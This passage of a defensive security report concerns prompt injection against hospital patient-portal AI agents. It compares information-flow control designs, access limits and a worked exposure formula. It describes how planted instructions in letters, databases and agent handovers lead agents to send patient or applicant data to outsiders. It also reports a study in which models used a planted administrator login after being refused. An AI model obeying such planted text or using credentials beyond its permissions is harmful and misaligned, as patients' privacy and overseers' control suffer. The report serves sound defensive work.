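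The portal agent could use the same kind of form. A model without tools would read the message about the blood pressure tablets and fill in three fields for the symptom (dizziness), the suspected medicine (one on her list), and the subject of her question (her latest blood test). Another model, with access to her chart, would see only the form and draft the reply. An instruction to fetch someone else's chart would not reach this second model, because the form has no field for it.

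The form would also leave out that she feels dizzy only when she stands up, or that she took two tablets by mistake, so the nurse should see the original message beside the draft. The form would not protect against a sentence planted in a scanned letter, so the model that reads the chart would have to use only structured data, such as test results, or receive letters through a form as well.

### How information-flow control works

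Information-flow control is a more general method, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. It attaches labels to data and checks them before the data goes anywhere. Two well-known versions for AI agents appeared in 2025: CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, and FIDES, which a Microsoft team describes in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). For the portal message, such a system would work roughly like this:

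1. *Label the data.* Each item gets a label for whether the hospital trusts its source and another for who may read it. The patient's potassium result is trusted, and she and her care team may read it. Her message is untrusted.
2. *Plan the steps.* A planning model sees the hospital's instruction to answer the message, but not the message. It decides to fetch the latest blood test and the medication list, have a reply drafted, and send it to the account that wrote in.
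3. *Hide the text.* Software stores the message under a name such as "message 1". The planner can pass this name to a tool without seeing the contents.
4. *Read it in quarantine.* A separate model without tools reads the message and the test results and writes a draft, which the software also stores under a name.
5. *Combine the labels.* The draft gets the strictest labels of everything that went into it.
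6. *Check before sending.* Ordinary software compares the draft's labels with the recipient and blocks the message if they don't match.

The rule for combining two items, A and B, is

Readers(draft) = Readers(A) ∩ Readers(B)

Suppose another patient's prescriptions got into the draft. The potassium result may be read only by the patient and the care team, and the prescriptions only by the other patient and the care team. Only the care team may read both, so the software won't send the draft to the patient. This holds even if the model paraphrased or encoded the prescriptions, because the check is based on the draft's sources, not its wording.

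CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan as a short program before any tool runs. The program can contain branches, such as "if the message mentions a blood test, fetch the latest results". Hostile text can influence which branch runs but can't add a new one. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by using software to check the entire program against a set of rules before it starts. A hospital could include a rule that rejects any plan that takes the recipient's address from the message.

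FIDES plans one step at a time. Its planner can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about hidden text and see the answer. This lets it handle more varied tasks, but each answer reveals a little of the hidden text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted FIDES to agents that operate a computer screen. Its version had to let the planner see yes-or-no values and then cap the number of steps, because unlimited questions could eventually reveal all of the hidden text.

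Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can stop data from flowing directly to the wrong reader, but their proof doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the agent's actions. For example, if an agent books an urgent appointment whenever a patient's potassium is high, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the test result.

### Security and task success in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded with the label checks on.

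Accounts of CaMeL's original results differ in emphasis. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL and FIDES complete up to 30% fewer tasks.

The most recent figures come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026), which tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent hands out work to others. The tests turned off CaMeL's label-based policies, so they measured only the protection from fixed plans. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% across five models, each tested on 949 attacked tasks. Two older models accounted for nearly all of the 12.9%. Without CaMeL, no attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable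 5.

CaMeL's measured benefit is small for the best current models. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the benchmark's fixed attacks, unlike the adjustable ones in Dziemian and colleagues' contest. The main reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

CaMeL still considerably reduces agents' ability to complete tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks without attacks, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points overall and 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

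All the attacks that still succeeded used the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction, which the coordinating agent never processed but passed on when it pasted the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. A hospital would have the same problem if a chart-summarising agent passed its text to an agent that writes to patients.

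Multi-CaMeL, the successor design by Peters-Gill and colleagues, uses separate channels for instructions and data, and its software rejects any instruction that contains tool output. No attack succeeded against it. Task success fell by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

A hospital should be wary of products that implement only part of such a design. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style gate on agents that run commands on a computer, and attack success hardly changed. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation of CaMeL.

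### Withdrawing access after a portal message

A simpler rule, which needs no labels on individual items, restricts the agent once it has read a portal message. Before the agent sees the message, the EHR records which patient it concerns and which account sent it. From then on, the record server refuses requests for any other patient's chart, and the messaging system delivers only to that account.

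This is most useful for agents whose access can't be limited to one patient's chart from the start. The agent that drafts replies overnight could use broad credentials to list the waiting messages by sender and time, then lose those credentials when it opens a message. After it drafts the reply, the software would clear its context and restore the credentials for the next message. The loss of work that Christodorescu and colleagues describe matters little here, because each message is a separate job.

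Withdrawing rights from a general assistant can greatly reduce how many tasks it completes. Costa and colleagues compared an ordinary agent with the same agent under checks that blocked consequential actions after it had read untrusted text. The table shows the share of tasks each completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Rights withdrawn | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
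| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text from the planner, as FIDES does, recovered part of the loss except in travel tasks, where the rules already allowed most actions. These figures are for general-purpose assistants running GPT-4o, and newer models handle the hidden text better. A portal reply agent should lose much less because it needs only one chart and one recipient after it has read the message.

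Researchers have since looked for safe ways to avoid or reverse the withdrawal. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a temporary copy of the agent reads the untrusted text and returns only fixed-choice fields. The software then discards the copy, and the main agent keeps its rights. This applies the form from the medical chatbot to any task. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected trials with three models, which completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks depending on the model and test. Without the temporary copies, one model's success on corporate tasks fell from 88% to 56.5%. An attacker can still influence the copy to return a false answer from the allowed choices.

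Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and can ask a person to vouch for a text. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions separately. With the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

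Endorsement suits a hospital less well. A nurse can vouch only for what she sees, and a letter can hide instructions in white or tiny type. If she endorsed the letter, the agent would trust the hidden instructions too.

### When the reply is the way out

An agent whose other outward channels have been withdrawn must still be able to reply to the sender, and that reply can carry patient data out. If the sender is the patient, an injected instruction can get her only her own data. But a thief using her account can obtain whatever the agent reads in her chart.

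Checks on an agent's messages have to consider what data went into each message and who will receive it. Controlling which channels the agent may use isn't enough. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that wherever email is allowed, a manipulated agent can put sensitive data in a plausible email. By default, FIDES treats an answer to its user as harmless, which makes sense for an employee's assistant. A hospital would have to change this setting if it built its portal agent as a chatbot with the patient as the user. Kravchenko and colleagues check answers to users by recipient, like any other message.

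Labels could help with the father's question about asthma. The hospital could mark his daughter's contraceptive prescription as readable only by her and her care team, and the software would then block any reply to him based on it. But nobody can yet track precisely which parts of a model's input influenced its answer, so a draft gets the strictest label on anything the model has read. If the model has read the daughter's whole chart, the software would block even a reply that mentions only her inhaler. To get a reply through, the hospital would have to give the drafting model only the asthma data or have a clinician approve the message. The label also doesn't protect the daughter against someone using her login.

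### When most of the chart is untrusted

Withdrawal and labelling both depend on the hospital being able to tell trusted text from untrusted text, but charts mix the two. Besides letters and scans, a chart contains clinicians' notes that quote patients or include passages copied from a referral. The EHR records who filed a note, but usually not who first wrote each sentence in it.

The safe choice is to treat all free text as untrusted, so an agent would lose its wider rights as soon as it opened a note. The reply agent could still do its job, since it keeps the one chart and one recipient it needs. But the rule would prevent an agent from searching the notes in many charts, for example to find every patient whose notes mention a reaction to a recalled drug.

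For such searches, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a pattern in which a separate model reads each document and returns only yes or no, and ordinary software collects the answers. A planted letter could then falsify the answer for its own patient but couldn't affect any other chart. For booking agents, they suggest withholding the descriptions of calendar events, which could contain planted text and aren't needed to find a free slot.

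None of this prevents hostile text from distorting the task itself. The health care study by Kearns, whose redesign followed the TRiSM (trust, risk and security management) framework, gives some idea of how much separation helps. In 100 trials for each route, attacks planted in retrieved X-ray records succeeded 31% of the time against the original design and 10% against the redesign. The success rate for attacks in clinical text fields fell from 42% to 25%.

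The two routes differed most when the attack aimed to change the diagnosis. Successful attacks through the X-ray records fell from 24 to 10 out of 50, while those through the text fields fell only from 23 to 22 out of 30. Kearns suggests that this is because the report-writing model received the text fields directly but received the records only as another agent's structured output. His explanation would fit the case for fixed-choice forms, but it remains a guess because he didn't log how each agent handled the records.

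The study's design supports little beyond the claim that the redesign as a whole was safer than the original. The original was weak because it reused one conversation for all users, and an injection in one person's request could retrieve another patient's report. Ending that practice may explain part of the drop in disclosed records from seven to none. The redesign stopped 43 attacks, but Kearns could credit a particular control with stopping at most 12 of them.

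He also proposes that software insert test results into a report after the model has finished writing, so that planted text can't change them. He hasn't tested this, but a hospital could easily do the same with the potassium value in a portal reply.

### Broad reading with controlled sending

One could object that hospitals should focus less on what an agent reads and more on what it sends. Reading alone doesn't give data to an outsider, and an agent that can't read an old letter may miss an allergy. The hospital could let the agent read whatever might help the patient, but fix the recipient, ban links and web requests, and have a nurse approve each reply. Willison's view that sending is usually the easiest condition to remove supports this approach, as do the drawbacks of withdrawing rights in the FIDES tests.

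A single hole in the controls on sending data exposes everything the agent can read, and such holes keep appearing. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. Images in those emails could pass data to an outside server when the user opened the message. In July he described how a researcher got around limits on the web addresses that Claude could visit and obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

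Restricting what an agent can send also doesn't prevent improper access inside the hospital. A manipulated agent could show a nurse a colleague's psychiatric notes that the nurse has no reason to see. European law treats preventing such access as a duty in itself, and the hospital would have to investigate the incident even if the data never left the building.

Limiting what an agent can read reduces the damage if a sending control fails, but it still leaves one patient's data exposed to whoever receives the reply. It also makes the agent more likely to miss something important. The two approaches can often be combined, because a patient's care rarely depends on other patients' charts. A reply agent could have broad access to one patient's chart and no access to any others. It would then need strict sending controls mainly to keep that patient's data from reaching the wrong recipient.

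Like inherited access, broad read access suits an assistant that answers only the treating doctor, as long as its answers can't load outside images or links. If the hospital later adds a button that lets the assistant send summaries to a referring clinic, all three conditions are present again, so the hospital should first review the assistant's access to charts.

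## One injected message under six access designs

A hospital can limit what its agent reads, what the agent sends, or how long an attack lasts. A worked example gives some idea of how much each limit helps. Suppose a hospital has 500,000 patient records and an agent that answers portal messages. An attacker sends a message with a hidden instruction to collect other patients' charts and send them to the attacker.

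### The formula

Expected records exposed per attempt = p × q × min(N, r × t)

- *p* is the chance that the injection works.
- *q* is the chance that an outward channel to the attacker is open.
- *N* is the number of reachable records.
- *r* is the rate at which the agent reads records.
- *t* is the time until a person or a program cuts off the agent's access.

The agent reads r × t records before it loses access, unless it runs out of records first, so the formula uses the smaller of r × t and the number of records available. A record counts as exposed if the attacker receives any part of it. The result is an average over many attempts, so a 1% chance of losing 1,000 records is an expected loss of 10.

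The formula assumes that the agent never reads the same chart twice and that an open channel can carry everything the agent reads. A single portal reply couldn't hold 200,000 charts, so the largest results apply to channels such as repeated web requests.

### Illustrative and sourced inputs

The hospital's size, *p*, *q*, the reading rate, the review delay and the rate cap are illustrative. Only the panel size (the number of patients assigned to one doctor) comes directly from a source. Published figures on injection rates, message volume and query limits help check whether the other inputs are plausible.

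The example sets *p* at 1%, near the low end of the 0.5% to 8.5% range that Dziemian and colleagues found in their contest. It sets *q* at 1 if the agent sends its own replies, and at a guessed 0.01 if the hospital has closed the outward channels but may have missed a gap.

The reading rate is five records a second. According to Oracle's *FAQs for the HL7 FHIR Standard*, the company agrees query limits with each customer to protect the EHR's performance, so there is no standard figure. Zus Health, a health data company, allows 20 requests a second from one internet address, according to Tomar (2023). Redox allows 10,000 requests every five minutes, or about 33 a second, according to its *Quotas and constraints*. If the agent needs four requests per record, such as one each for laboratory results, prescriptions, allergies and vital signs, it can read five records a second at 20 requests a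 second.

Some limits are much tighter, such as the 100 calls an hour in HealthPartners' *FHIR Interoperability Product*. But one type of call requests everything about a patient, so an attacker could still get 100 charts an hour.

Bulk exports would make the formula useless, because one request can return thousands of patients' records. SMART Health IT's *Vendor Tips & Tricks* reports that an Oracle export group can hold up to 20,000 patients. Epic recommends exporting no more than 1,000 at once and by default allows an app one export per group every 24 hours. A reply agent doesn't need bulk exports, and in this example the hospital hasn't allowed them. Any rate cap should also count patients rather than requests.

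The review delay is 12 hours, which is the average wait if the hospital checks the log once every 24 hours and an attack is equally likely to start at any time.

US family doctors' own estimates of their panel size averaged 1,933 patients between 2017 and 2023, with a standard deviation of 1,330, according to *Physician and Practice Characteristics Associated with Family Physician Panel Size* (Bazemore, Morgan and Grumbach, 2025). The Veterans Health Administration's standard panel size is 1,200 patients.

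AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports that active patients in Epic's data wrote an average of 2.50 portal messages each in 2025, up from 0.99 in 2020. At that rate, the example hospital would get about 3,400 messages a day if all its patients were active, and a doctor with an average panel would get about 13.

### Six designs

*Inherited access.* The agent works under a nurse's login that opens all 500,000 charts, and nobody reviews the log. The agent could read every chart in under 28 hours. The expected exposure is 0.01 × 1 × 500,000, or 5,000 records per attempt.

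*Inherited access with same-day log review.* In 12 hours the agent can read 5 × 43,200, or 216,000 records, so the expected exposure is 2,160 records. This assumes that reviewers recognise every attack, which is optimistic because audit software fails to explain many legitimate accesses. If reviewers missed half the attacks and nothing else stopped the missed ones, the expected exposure would be 3,580 records.

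*Inherited access with a rate cap.* The hospital keeps the same-day review and limits the agent to 30 patients an hour under each clinician's login. The agent can then read at most 360 records in 12 hours, and the expected exposure is 3.6 records.

This cap would seldom interfere with ordinary work. *More Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Micek and colleagues, 2024) found that primary care doctors at the University of Wisconsin received 15.3 requests for medical advice through the portal per eight hours of clinic in 2022–23. Adding the phone calls, prescriptions, test results and electronic consultations that the study counted brings the total to only about eight messages an hour. A cap of 30 for the entire example hospital would be far too low, because the hospital gets over 140 portal messages an hour. With a separate cap for each clinician's agent, however, an attacker who compromised 20 agents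 could get 7,200 records in 12 hours.

Under the *clinician's own panel* design, the agent can open only the charts of one doctor's 1,933 patients. It could read them all in under six and a half minutes, so same-day review would not reduce the number exposed. The expected exposure is 19.3 charts.

A panel limit is awkward where staff share the work of answering messages. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) reports that regional staff at Kaiser Permanente Northern California resolved 31.9% of the 4.8 million messages they evaluated before the messages reached a doctor's inbox. *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages* reports that at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, several clinicians or office staff may be able to view and answer messages sent to one clinician.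 A hospital could limit the agent to the panel of the doctor the patient wrote to, regardless of who answers. If it gave the agent access to the panels of a ten-doctor team instead, one successful attack could expose over 19,000 records.

*One patient.* The agent can open only the chart of the patient the message concerns, so the expected exposure is 0.01. If the attacker writes from his own account, that chart is his own.

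Oracle already has a similar rule for apps that clinicians open inside a patient's chart. These apps must not give access to patient lists or other patients' data, and developers who left in a patient search had to remove it and restart validation. The rule is meant to keep users from confusing one patient with another, but it would also help against injection.

*Broad reading with outward channels closed.* The agent can read all 500,000 charts, but it can't make web requests or include links, and a nurse has to approve every reply. With same-day review, the expected exposure is 0.01 × 0.01 × 216,000, or 21.6.

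This average is close to the panel limit's, but the risks are very different. Each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing 1,933 patients under the panel limit, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing 216,000 under broad reading with closed channels. A hospital might reasonably prefer the smaller, more frequent loss, because a breach of 216,000 records would be much harder to recover from. With closed channels, the manipulated agent would still read the charts in 1 in 100 attempts, even if no data left the hospital.

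All the designs in the table except plain inherited access include same-day review.

| Design | Records read before cut-off | Expected exposure per attempt | Main cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited access | 500,000 | 5,000 | Little extra work | One success can expose every chart |
| Inherited access, same-day review | 216,000 | 2,160 | Reviewers' time | An agent reads much faster than people review |
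| Inherited access, rate cap | 360 | 3.6 | Delays at busy times | An attacker can choose a few valuable charts |
| Clinician's own panel | 1,933 | 19.3 | Problems when staff share messages | The agent can read the panel in minutes |
| One patient | 1 | 0.01 | Staff must handle tasks that need a second chart | That patient's data can reach the wrong person |
| Broad reading, channels closed | 216,000 | 21.6 | A nurse approves each reply, and the agent can't look things up online | One gap can expose everything the agent has read |

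### When the attacker keeps trying

At a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Spread over a month, 100 messages would be about 0.1% of the example hospital's portal traffic. They would be easier to spot if they came from one account, since AJMC reports that patients who send messages average 5.4 a year.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the table compares measured success rates with the rates expected if they were. The Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 figures come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and the older Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

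| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The 63% figure for a 1% success rate is therefore probably too high, but the true figure could still be large. Newer models may resist injection better. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

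A long run of failed attacks doesn't prove that an agent is safe either. Willison (2026) argues that 6,000 failed attempts give no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. Even if every future attack resembled those 6,000 and each attempt were independent, the success rate could still be as high as 0.05% (95% confidence limit). At that rate, inherited access with same-day review would expose an average of 108 records per attempt.

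### Which limit matters most

The value of fast detection depends on how much the agent can reach. This table shows how many records the agent could read after a successful injection.

| Time until cut-off | Inherited access | Rate cap | Own panel | One patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3,000 | 5 | 1,933 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 18,000 | 30 | 1,933 | 1 |
| 12 hours | 216,000 | 360 | 1,933 | 1 |
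| 30 days | 500,000 | 21,600 | 1,933 | 1 |

With inherited access, cutting the delay from 12 hours to ten minutes reduces the exposure 72-fold. Without a rate cap, the hospital would have to stop the agent within 72 seconds to match the cap's 360 records. That would require software, because a person reading a log could not react so quickly. The cap's protection also depends on detection, since a theft unnoticed for a month could still expose 21,600 records.

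Short-lived tokens help only if the agent's software can't keep renewing them. By default, an Oracle token lasts 570 seconds, long enough to read 2,850 records at five a second. Apps can request a refresh token that lets them renew access while the user stays logged in.

Changing *p* or *q* changes every design's exposure in the same proportion. Switching from GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1%) to Opus 5 (0.2%) reduces exposure about 15-fold. But with inherited access and same-day review, Opus 5's expected exposure would still be 432 records per attempt, compared with 0.031 for Sol limited to one patient.

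Closing outward channels reduces exposure 100-fold if *q* falls from 1 to 0.01. Broad reading would match the panel limit if *q* were about 0.009, and the one-patient limit if *q* were about 1 in 216,000. A hospital probably could never show that its controls were reliable enough to meet the one-patient figure.

In this example, limiting the agent to one patient's records reduces exposure the most. The ranking of the other limits depends on the inputs. For instance, if the record system allowed only 100 charts an hour, the agent could read 1,200 in 12 hours, and a panel limit of 1,933 wouldn't reduce the exposure.

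The limits also work better together. Christodorescu and colleagues consider least privilege necessary against prompt injection but think designers must combine it with defences that separate instructions from data. Those defences lower *p* in the formula, while least privilege lowers *N*.

A low *N* holds only if the agent can't find other credentials. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) planted an administrator's login in an application table and gave six small models restricted database access. The models used the login in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. This rate was low partly because the models seldom saw the login. Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. Larger models may behave differently, but a hospital should keep passwords and spare tokens out of anything its agent can read.

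### What the count misses

The formula counts every record equally, but leaking 360 appointment times may do less harm than leaking one HIV result, and the Finnish nurse's case concerned a single chart. An attacker who wants a particular person's chart needs only one read, so a rate cap is almost useless against him. The one-patient limit would stop him unless he could take over that person's account or plant text in their chart.

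The formula also leaves out disclosures that happen without an attack, such as the reply that tells the father about his daughter's contraceptive prescription. In such cases *p* is zero, so the formula gives an expected exposure of zero.

It also does not cover damage to the records. Kaya and colleagues found that narrow permissions did not stop injected instructions from deleting data when the agent's role allowed it to delete individual rows. On four of the eight database systems where they tested such permissions, the loss of original data barely changed, and these deletions caused between a third and just over half of that loss. Their test used a synthetic shop database, but the same would apply to an agent that can edit charts. The portal reply agent should therefore have read-only access.

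Finally, the formula does not count the harm of blocking data that the agent needs. If narrow access left an important fact out of a hypothetical 1% of drafts, the example hospital would have 34 such drafts a day, and nurses would have to notice what was missing. Liu and colleagues found that 32.8% of patient messages were about medications, so withholding allergies or prescriptions could affect a large share of replies.

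This risk comes mainly from withholding parts of the patient's own chart, which doesn't lower the count at all.
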